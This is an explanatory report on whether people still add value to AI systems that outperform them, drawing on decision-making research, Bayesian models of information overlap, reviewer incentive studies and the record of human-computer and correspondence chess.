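# Whether people still add value once AI outperforms them

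## What it means for people to add value to a stronger AI

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system working together do better at a task than either does alone. The idea comes from research on human-computer interaction and decision-making. Its standard example is chess, where for some years a human player with a computer, called a "centaur", could beat either a person or a computer playing alone. People can predictably help an AI that is worse than they are, but whether they still add anything to one that outperforms them is a harder question.

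Plans in several fields assume that people still add value once AI outperforms them. By late 2025, 21% of US workers reported doing at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year before, according to Pew Research Center figures that Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Much of the reassurance those workers hear is a claim about complementarity, that AI will not replace them because a person and an AI together outperform the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes how, in medicine and the courts, the AI typically advises while an expert makes the decision and is accountable for it.

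AI safety relies on the same belief. Developers train and check their models partly against human judgements. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn that human judgement is becoming the weakest part of this process as outputs grow longer and more complex. They hope to combine human and AI judgements so that each catches the other's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) set the same goal for overseeing systems that surpass human experts.

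If people don't add value to a stronger AI, a hospital that lets doctors overrule a more accurate diagnostic AI pays more for worse diagnoses. Similarly, a laboratory that lets human raters correct a better AI judge trains its models on worse judgements.

### Three comparisons

One can compare a team of a person and an AI with the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two is better. The team has complementarity only if it beats the better of the two. Ferrario and colleagues express this condition in terms of loss, a measure of how far a set of answers is from the truth. The team's loss must be smaller than both the person's loss and the AI's loss. When the AI is the stronger partner, the team must therefore beat the AI, and beating the person is not enough.

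Augmentation means that a person keeps doing the work with AI help, while automation means that the AI does the task without a person deciding or correcting anything. With augmentation, people can perform much better than they would unaided and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use "human augmentation" when the team beats the person alone, and "synergy" for what this report calls complementarity. They observe that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems implicitly mean synergy, since otherwise one would use whichever of the two was better alone.

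An invented example shows how far apart the comparisons can lie. Suppose a task with yes-or-no answers, on which a person alone is right 70% of the time, an AI alone 85%, and the person with the AI's advice 80%. Against the person, the team has gained ten points. Against the AI it has lost five, and the cheapest way to improve the team would be to send the person home. One way in which those figures could come about, over 100 cases, is this:

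| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 62 |
| Only the person | 8 | 3 |
| Only the AI | 23 | 15 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

When the person and the AI agree, the team keeps their shared answer, so the person can change the score only in the 31 cases where they disagree. The person corrects three of the AI's wrong answers but overrides eight of its right ones, a net loss of five points. A person who accepted every AI answer would have scored 85, and one who chose correctly in every disagreement would have scored 93.

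The eight cases that only the person gets right are the most this person could add to accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning predicts better. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish two ways in which complementarity can fail. There may be too few such cases for even perfect use of the advice to improve accuracy, or the person may fail to pick them out. Better training or a better screen can help only with the second problem.

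Real teams do get results like the invented team's. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. A report that compared only people with and without the advice would make this look like a large success, even though the AI did better alone.

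The baselines can also move. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which people's unaided score falls from 80 to 70 while their score with AI help falls from 90 to 85. The team's advantage over the unaided person grows from 10 points to 15, even though both scores fall. If the AI alone scores a steady 75, the team's margin over whichever scores higher alone, the person or the AI, stays at 10. So a widening gap between assisted and unassisted people may mean that the assistance is getting better or that people are getting worse without it.

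Complementarity is a limited yardstick even when measured properly. It only requires the team to do better than either member alone, so a team that is right 45% of the time has it if the person alone is right 40% of the time and the AI 42%. One can establish it only afterwards, on cases whose true answers are known, so it does not help a doctor with a patient in the room decide whom to believe. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, the definition also ignores the size of the gain and the time, training and attention it took.

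### Two ways of misusing advice

The team in the invented example made two opposite kinds of error. In five cases the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces such errors. In eight cases the person held on to a wrong answer when the AI was right. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows the machine is more accurate, could explain these errors, but so could attachment to one's own first answer.

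Neither a tendency to trust AI nor a tendency to distrust it is always a mistake. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists all eight combinations of a right or wrong person, a right or wrong AI and a right or wrong final decision, and names the bias that would favour each. It pairs algorithm aversion with the case in which a person rightly replaces a mistaken AI's answer with another. A distrustful user catches more of the AI's errors but also rejects more of its correct answers. Distrust needs to fall on the cases where the AI is wrong, and a general attitude towards machines, positive or negative, cannot ensure that.

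Jain and colleagues note that contrastive explanations, which set out the case for one answer against the case for another, reduce over-reliance on AI but increase under-reliance. Aversion to algorithms should not be treated as a fixed trait. In a well-known experiment, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement, even though the algorithm did better on average. Steyvers and Kumar object that participants in such studies chose only once and never learned how their choice affected their results. In later experiments, where people made many choices and could take the advice case by case, no general aversion appeared.

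People hoped to combine the strengths of humans and machines long before present-day AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers have divided work by such lists ever since. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They object that adding a person to an automated process creates a new system with its own failures, such as a reviewer who approves everything or a slow one who holds up a fast machine. The team's performance therefore cannot be predicted from the two lists.

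### What a person can add besides accuracy

So far we have considered only whether people help get the right answer. They may also speed up the work, lower its cost, or add value unrelated to performance.

People are usually slow and expensive next to software, and they tire, as Crootof and colleagues remark. Reading what AI produces also takes time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything produced by their AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). But a person who steers a system away from a bad approach early can save a great deal of wasted work, and a way of combining people and AI can be worth adopting for its savings alone. In the MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, which Heydari discusses, AI helped decide whether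 one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find cancers. Reading workload was 44.3% lower than with the usual two readers, and the cancer detection rate was similar. That is a good reason to prefer the new workflow, but it doesn't show whether radiologists with AI outperform the AI alone, which would require measuring the AI by itself under comparable conditions.

People can add value in ways other than improving performance, though these contributions are easier to name than to measure. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can change each AI decision before it takes effect. Besides correcting errors, the person may take over or shut the system down in an emergency, give reasons to the people affected, protect their dignity, or bear responsibility when things go wrong. Obtaining consent is a similar contribution,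 since a patient may agree to surgery on a doctor's advice but refuse it on a program's, regardless of which is more often right.

People can also check what the system is trying to do, which is the role that matters most to AI safety. High accuracy on a test shows that a system can give right answers, but not that it will keep giving them when its aims differ from those of its users. Someone outside the system has to be able to notice if that happens. This role depends more on the person's own accuracy than the others do. A person can take the blame for a decision without understanding it, but cannot check the system without being able to tell good output from bad.

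Evidence about whether people make one of these contributions does not show whether they make the others. A trial in which doctors lower an AI's accuracy is a reason not to use them as a second opinion, but it does not show who should face the family after a missed tumour. It is just as wrong, and perhaps more common, to infer that a human's overrides are correct because a hospital needs a responsible human. Vaccaro and colleagues allow that doing better with AI than the person would alone may be the right standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Where no such reason applies, Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved in the decision if following the AI every time would do as well.

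### What it would mean for the human contribution to last

People who disagree about whether the human contribution will survive are often talking about different things. Some are talking about a fixed task, such as reading one kind of scan, where the person's ability stays roughly the same while the AI improves each year. The question is then whether the team's lead over the AI alone shrinks, vanishes or holds. Nearly all the controlled evidence is about this question.

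The tasks that make up a job can change. According to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees by August 2026, and employees turned to building tools for monitoring the agents' work. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. A programmer may no longer add anything to writing a function but add a good deal to choosing what to build, so the job remains, at least for those who already have it.

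People might keep paid work across the economy even if AI did every task better. They can still earn a living if machine time is scarce and worth more elsewhere, which economists call comparative advantage, or if customers want a person to do the work. This could hold without complementarity in any single task. Conversely, human-AI teams could outperform AI alone in every office while needing half as many people.

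There are four main views on whether people will keep adding value to a stronger AI. Some hold that complementarity is a passing phase. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that software is already in its centaur phase and that the phase may be very short, according to an interview reported in Infobae's *La "fase centauro"* (2026). Others expect complementarity to last wherever people know or want things that the AI does not, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) bases a mathematical model on the share of the AI's information that the person already has. A third group thinks that systems can be designed for complementarity, by giving people the right part of the task or, as *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* proposes, feedback that could teach them when to trust the AI. A fourth group thinks that complementarity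 matters less than human control, because someone must be responsible for decisions that affect people's lives however well the AI performs. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* states this view plainly.

A person can hold more than one of these positions. Amodei said in the same interview that demand for software engineers might rise during the centaur phase, so the phase could be temporary and the job market could still be good for several years. The positions conflict at the last step of the sequence Infobae describes, in which AI does part of the work under supervision, then all of it under supervision, and then no longer needs supervision. Those who care most about control would not remove a supervisor only because the supervisor no longer improves the work.

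## What theory predicts as AI accuracy rises

As an AI becomes more accurate, a human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. Simple arithmetic shows when the reviewer starts to do more harm than good. A fuller model of how people combine evidence shows what could delay or prevent this.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI is right with probability p. A reviewer fixes a share c of its errors and spoils a share b of its right answers. Errors make up 1 − p of all cases, so the reviewer changes accuracy by

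(1 − p)c − pb

This is positive only while p is below c/(c + b). Take a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one right answer in twenty (b = 0.05). Over 100 cases:

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.95 | −4.45 |

The break-even point is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row and starts to lower accuracy only because the AI improves. At an AI accuracy of 99%, the same reviewer would be worth keeping only if they spoiled no more than one right answer in 200. The invented team in the previous section fixed 3 of 15 errors and spoiled 8 of 85 right answers, so its break-even point is 68%, well below the AI's accuracy of 85%.

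The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each error the reviewer catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the break-even point rises from 91% to 99%. A reviewer can therefore reduce overall accuracy and still be worth having, as long as the errors they catch are sufficiently more serious than the ones they introduce.

Shi and colleagues measured the formula's inputs on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Only the human answer was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 15.5%. Replacing every model answer with the human one would therefore have cut accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%, but always choosing correctly between the two would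 have raised it to 78.0%. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models still often failed, so these figures probably overstate how much people could correct AI in ordinary work.

People who saw three candidate answers from the model before deciding were right on only 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong (c), compared with 36.7% for people without help. They were also wrong less often on questions the model got right (b). Because c fell further than b, the break-even point dropped from about 61% to about 56%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the two conditions does not isolate the effect of the suggestions.

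### What the person and the AI each know

The formula takes c and b as given, but in practice they depend on what the person knows that the AI doesn't and on how well the person combines that knowledge with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (February 2026), by Saurabh Amin and five co-authors at MIT and Northwestern University, models both factors.

Suppose a valuer and an AI each estimate the price at which a house will sell. Both start from the rough idea that anyone in the trade would have before looking at the house, which statisticians call a prior. The valuer then visits the house, the AI searches the sales records, and each condenses what they find into one estimate, called a signal. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by its average squared error. The prior has precision k, the person's signal has precision h and the AI's signal has precision a. Loss in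 the model is the average squared error after combining the prior with the signals available, which is 1/(k + h) for the person alone and 1/(k + a) for the AI alone. The AI is therefore more accurate than the person when a is greater than h.

Each signal is an average of many small, equally informative cues, such as the floor area, the price next door or a smell of damp. The more cues a source has, the higher its precision. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses 20 cues and the valuer already has nine of them, λ is 0.45. At λ = 1, the AI offers the valuer nothing new.

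Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the kind of task and stays roughly constant as the AI improves. If a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool of accessible information, the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar cues stay steady. We can then hold overlap (λ) fixed, raise the AI's accuracy (a), and see how the team's performance changes.

They then split the benefit of AI help to the person into two parts:

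gain over the person alone = value of the new information − cost of misuse

The value of the new information is the gain to someone who uses the AI's signal perfectly. The loss from misuse is the average squared distance between that perfect user's estimate and the person's actual estimate. When the loss exceeds the value, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

An AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much useful new information it gives an expert. An AI that detects the same things in an X-ray as the expert does adds almost nothing. In a hypothetical example from Amin and colleagues, the AI adds much more. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%, which may be too low to start treatment. If both flag the same patient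 and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

### Why a perfect user of advice never loses

A perfect user of AI advice knows how reliable their own signal and the AI's signal are, and how much the two overlap. They give weight only to the part of the AI's signal that they did not already know, and they give their own signal no weight when it is worthless. The combination can therefore never do worse than the AI alone, however strong the AI becomes. In the model, the combination does strictly better unless the AI already has every cue that the person has.

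On yes-or-no questions, a perfect reviewer overrides the AI only when all the evidence, taken together, makes the AI's answer more likely wrong than right. Some overrides will be mistakes, but on average they correct more errors than they introduce, so the net change in the override formula can't be negative.

This standard is very demanding because the user has to know when the two sources tend to agree and which is more likely to be right when they don't. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that without this knowledge, any fixed rule for combining two parties' probability estimates will in some setting do worse than the weaker party. The only exceptions are rules that always follow the same party unless the other is completely certain. A rule that switches when the other is 95% sure can still fail, because a person who is usually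 right at that level of confidence may be right much less often when the AI disagrees.

Even a rational person may not know how good the AI is, since models change constantly and people put them to new uses. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows everything about their own signal and the AI's except how closely the AI's tracks the truth. A scientist can be in this position, because asking a language model to predict a thousand experiments costs little and running them costs a lot. If the AI's errors tend to run opposite to the person's, and its predictions track the truth to at least some minimum degree, the person can use it in a way that guarantees doing better than they would alone. If the errors run in the same direction, that guarantee exists only when the AI is accurate enough and the person inaccurate enough. In data on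 forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that human and model errors did run in the same direction. Telling the models to concentrate on what others might miss weakened the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Complementarity also requires beating the AI alone, which would be harder still to guarantee when the AI is the stronger of the two.

### When people count the same evidence twice

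Amin and colleagues next consider correlation neglect, in which a person judges the reliability of each source correctly but treats the AI's advice as independent evidence, even where it rests on cues they already have. If the valuer and the AI both relied on the price next door, the valuer counts that price twice and mistakes the AI's agreement for confirmation. Economists have documented this mistake in experiments on how people form beliefs, and a radiology experiment described in the section on experiments across tasks found it in doctors.

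The loss of a person who uses AI in this way is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

The first term is the person's loss if the sources were independent. The second is a penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Comparing this loss with that of the person alone gives the augmentation threshold. AI help improves on the person alone when

a > (k + h)(2λ − 1)

If the person already knows fewer than half of the AI's cues, the right-hand side is negative, so an AI of any quality helps. If they know more than half, a weak AI does harm, because it mostly repeats what the person knows and the person treats this as new information.

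Comparing it with the loss of the AI alone gives the automation threshold. The AI alone beats the person with AI help when

2λa(k + a) > h(k + h + a)

Solving for a, this happens once the AI's precision exceeds

[h − 2λk + √((h − 2λk)² + 8λh(k + h))] / 4λ

Human-AI complementarity exists only in the range between the two thresholds, and this range exists only if λ is below 1/2 + h/(2(k + h)).

Suppose that the prior and the person both have precision 1. Complementarity then requires an overlap below 0.75, and the AI becomes the stronger partner as soon as its precision passes 1. Three levels of overlap give three patterns:

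| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

People add value to a stronger AI only in the part of the middle column above 1. At an overlap of 0.67, that range is narrow, ending when the AI is about a tenth more precise than the person. At 0.85 there is no such range, and the best policy is for the person to work without the AI until the AI is good enough to work alone.

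The loss at an overlap of 0.45 shows how much of the decline comes from misuse:

| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who counts shared evidence twice | Perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| 1.55 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.373 |
| 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

At a precision of 2, the person who double-counts now performs worse than the AI, and the perfect user outperforms it by only 0.002. By then the AI has 90% of the person's cues, so there is little left to add. An advantage that small would rarely justify the person's time.

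### Whether automation is inevitable

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it stagnates. In the inequality for automation, the left side grows with the square of the AI's precision a, while the right side grows only in proportion to a. So with any positive overlap, the AI alone does better once its precision passes some finite level.

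At zero overlap the left side is always zero, so the team stays ahead however accurate the AI becomes, but its lead shrinks. If the prior and the person both have a precision of 1, the team's loss is about 8% lower than the AI's when the AI has a precision of 10, and about 1% lower when it has a precision of 100. The team keeps this lead only if the person gives the AI's advice enough weight.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, adapts the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, a weight that people apply to the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning no discount. Someone with zero overlap and a trust of at least one half always improves on the AI. If trust is below one half, the AI alone does better once its capability (the counterpart of precision) reaches 1/(1 − 2 × trust) times the person's.

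They estimated trust from ChatBench, an experiment in which people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone, then after seeing the answer of one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285, about a quarter of what it deserved. With that much trust and no overlap, the AI alone outperforms the person and AI together once it has 2.3 times the person's capability. If the person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the AI would have to be right on about 79%.

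The teams did roughly what the theory predicts. People with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time and GPT-4o alone 88.4%, while people with Llama scored 79.5% against Llama's 78.7%, a statistical tie. But the cause was different from the one in the February model. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely. People lost accuracy mainly because they held on to their own answers too often. This supports the general claim that misuse can outweigh new information, but it makes correlation neglect a doubtful explanation for quiz questions of this kind. The stronger AI also overlapped less with people, by more than chance would explain, so overlap is not a fixed property of the task.

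Kong and colleagues simulated how teams would have done with better use of the AI. Their rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. When the person and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, while people had chosen it 70% of the time. This raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o's own score, which anyone could have matched by accepting all of its answers.

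The conclusion that automation is unavoidable also assumes that people's habits don't change. People who learn to trust a good AI delay automation. According to Kong and colleagues, for someone who neglects an overlap of 0.5, raising trust from 0.5 to 1 moves the automation threshold from 1.41 to 1.62 times the person's capability. The threshold disappears only if the person also learns which parts of the advice are new.

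Better AI can also change people's habits for the worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a larger and better AI raises the pair's output, because the worker can safely spread the same effort over more projects. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range each improvement in the AI lowers the pair's total output. A worker who underrates it still gains from improvements, but more slowly. The paper shows that the decline is mathematically possible but does not estimate how often it happens. Even so, the result goes against the assumption that a stronger AI at worst leaves people's behaviour unchanged.

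The share of errors that a reviewer catches may fall as the AI improves, even if the reviewer's judgement is excellent. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, modelled reviewers who never make a right answer wrong but have to be paid to look carefully. If the employer pays only for accuracy, reviewers earn nearly as much by accepting every answer as by checking every answer when errors are rare, so the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. Under simple pay schemes, it grows at least in inverse proportion to the error rate, so the minimum is five times as high at 1% errors as at 5%. They propose planting wrong AI answers and paying a bonus for catching them, which keeps reviewers alert at a finite cost however accurate the AI is. This works only if reviewers cannot tell the planted errors from the real ones.

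### Evidence the AI cannot obtain

In the model, the AI's precision has a ceiling, because the AI draws its cues from a limited pool of accessible information and stops improving once it has used them all. The valuer may have cues from outside the pool, such as the smell of damp or a seller's remark about needing to move by June. If the ceiling is below the automation threshold, the valuer keeps adding value to a stronger AI indefinitely, even while counting some evidence twice. Amin and colleagues include the pool in their model but leave out this ceiling when they call automation inevitable.

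When the prior and the valuer both have precision 1 and the overlap is 0.45, the AI never overtakes the team if more than about 30% of the valuer's evidence is unavailable to the AI. Suppose the AI could in principle obtain a share s of the valuer's cues. Those cues make up 45% of the pool, so an AI that had used the whole pool would have a precision of s/0.45, which exceeds the threshold of 1.55 only if s is above about 0.70. With s at 0.6, for example, the AI stops improving at a precision of 1.33, a third higher than the valuer's. Its loss is then 0.429, compared with 0.500 for the valuer alone and 0.408 for the valuer with the AI's help.

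Private evidence is the best theoretical reason to expect people to add lasting value in some kinds of work, but this holds only while the AI lacks that evidence. A damp sensor in the wall or a recording of the talk with the seller would give the AI cues that only the valuer had, and Amin and colleagues accept that new sensors and new types of data can change the overlap between person and AI. The evidence also has to be informative. A valuer adds nothing by noticing things the AI can't if those things don't affect the price. Developers can lower the overlap by training an AI to predict what people miss. In the yes-or-no model, this makes the team more accurate even if the AI itself gets no better.

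Private evidence will often matter only in some cases, which is an argument for sending the person only those cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, showed that a combination cannot beat both partners if one does better on every type of case. Selective review therefore needs at least one type of case on which the person is better than the AI, even if the AI is better overall. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the corresponding break-even rule that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the model is. In its environmental case study, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to break even.

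The hard part is knowing when to use the human's answer instead of the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between them, mostly by how confident each source was. Even when they picked the best policy for each set-up in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

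## The record of human-computer chess

Chess players have had longer than almost anyone to learn when to overrule a stronger machine. They began playing with computers as partners in 1998, a year after a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match. Some still do, in games that allow several days for each move.

### From opponent to partner

In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, he describes how quickly computers improved. He narrowly beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost a six-game rematch in May 1997 (*Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*, 2017). The best players could still compete with cheaper programs for a while, and in 2003 Kasparov drew two matches against programs running on commercial servers. He writes that such contests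 held little interest after 2004 because the computers had become too strong.

By then Kasparov had tried using the computer as a partner. In 1998 he introduced Advanced Chess in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC running the software of his choice, which worked out tactics and caught blunders so that the players could concentrate on planning. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, which Kasparov attributed to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculation. The match could not test for complementarity, because both men had a computer and no computer played alone, but it does suggest that the same software can help the weaker player more.

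León hosted further events until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won from 1999 to 2001 and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a page on a personal website.

### Freestyle chess and the better process

Freestyle chess put human-computer teams against computers playing alone. Entrants could use any machines and team up with anyone. The German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele ran eight such tournaments online between 2005 and 2008. They were called PAL/CSS after the magazine and their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi.

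By Kasparov's account, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers in the 2005 event. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters and of entrants with more computing power. Kasparov credits their skill at getting the computers to analyze the right positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process outperformed both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

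The Hydra result is good evidence that people could once add value to a machine that outplayed them, since the laptop was much weaker than Hydra. The evidence for the claim about process is weaker, because one tournament cannot separate the effect of the winners' method from luck or from their having three computers. The date also matters, because theory predicts that teamwork helps most when the partners are nearly equal, and by Kasparov's own chronology the tournament took place within about a year of when computers clearly passed the best players.

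### Regan's test of the freestyle teams

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used Stockfish 4, a later chess program, to judge 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the eight freestyle tournaments. He compared them with 849 performances by computers playing alone in the same years, 425 from international computer competitions and 424 from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests chess programs.

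Regan used three measures:

- Move matching is the percentage of moves that are the same as Stockfish's choice.
- Raw error is the average amount by which a player's moves fall short of Stockfish's choice, on Stockfish's own evaluation of the position.
- Scaled error adjusts this for how far ahead one side already is, because players make larger raw errors in lopsided positions.

Both error measures leave out positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

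Regan ranked all the performances on each measure and counted how many of the top places went to freestyle teams. Two groups of equal size and quality would each take about half. On move matching, the freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures they took slightly less than half, mainly because the CEGT engines did well. When Regan added engines from the five years after 2008, the teams kept their lead in move matching.

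A player's average error is the share of moves that differ from Stockfish's, multiplied by how much worse those moves are on average. If a team matches Stockfish more often than another player but has the same average error, its differing moves must be worse on average. This could happen if people sometimes insisted on a bad idea, but Regan's rankings cover only the best performances, so they cannot establish that it did.

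The comparison was also unequal in other ways. The CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, whereas freestyle teams started with 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The extra time probably improved the engines' results. Measuring how often a team matched a strong engine's moves, however, favored the teams, because it partly measures how closely they followed engines. Regan had already repeated his original 2010 study for a related reason: he had judged those games with the engine Rybka 3, and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. His results suggest that the best freestyle teams were at least level with the engines of their day, but had no clear lead on average error, the more direct measure of quality.

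### The gap today

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

According to the technology site TechSpot, the current Stockfish is rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. With that gap, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about one point in 100 games, for example from two draws and 98 losses. This is only an estimate because engines earn their ratings by playing each other, as *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) points out, and ratings from different pools of players are not exactly comparable.

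People still pay to watch human players, although engines such as Stockfish play better moves. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, offered $1,428,500 in prizes at its 2024 world rapid and blitz championships, and FIDE (2026) has since made a new championship tour one of the routes to the world title. Playing for spectators is a different kind of human contribution, and it depends on keeping engines out of the game. Professionals prepare with engines but may not consult them while playing.

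### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players may use engines throughout the game. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) gives them 50 days for every ten moves. They can also consult both databases of past games and tables that solve every endgame with up to seven pieces. Each entrant is therefore a human-AI team with far more time than a freestyle team had.

In the 1960s, before engines were useful, Hans Berliner won the world title with 14 points out of 16. The federation's results show that winning margins have since narrowed. The figures below for the earlier finals come from *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final*, *World Championship 29 Final* and *World Championship 30 Final*.

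| Final | Games per player | Winner's wins | Winner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 24th | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| 29th | 16 | 3 | 9½ |
| 30th | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 32nd | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 33rd | 16 | 1, after an opponent died | 8½, shared by ten players |

In the 32nd ICCF world championship final, which ran from 2020 to 2022, 119 of the 136 games (87.5%) were draws. Steffen Bock lost 13 of the other 17, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on the Chess.com forum. Without his games, the share of draws rises to 116 in 120, or 97%. In the 33rd final, 126 games were draws and the other ten were wins against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, calls the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final were complete and all of them were draws, according to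 Tani's 2026 report, though the remaining games could still produce a winner.

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final with two wins and 14 draws. He tied with three others on nine points and took the title on tie-break by a quarter of a point. If either of his wins had been a draw, he would have finished behind all three. His wins came against Miroslav Michálek and Bock. Edwards attributes one of them to a clerical error, and The Spectator Australia likewise describes one as a trivial blunder that must have been clerical. Bock's losses also look odd, as a contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of them through Stockfish and found the final positions even. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, concludes that technical issues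 decided the title more than pure skill.

### What the champion thinks he added

Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says the person's job is to tell the engines where to look. His two servers can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but he argues that no serious player lets the engines choose the moves.

Edwards's best example is his win against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in a 2017 tournament. On move 12, Edwards made a bishop move that seems to lose a knight. Engines rejected it, and could run for days without changing that evaluation. Edwards had analysed the line as far as a bishop sacrifice on move 16, and when he ran the engines from that position, they evaluated it as winning for White. He had recognised the sacrifice partly because he had written a book about it.

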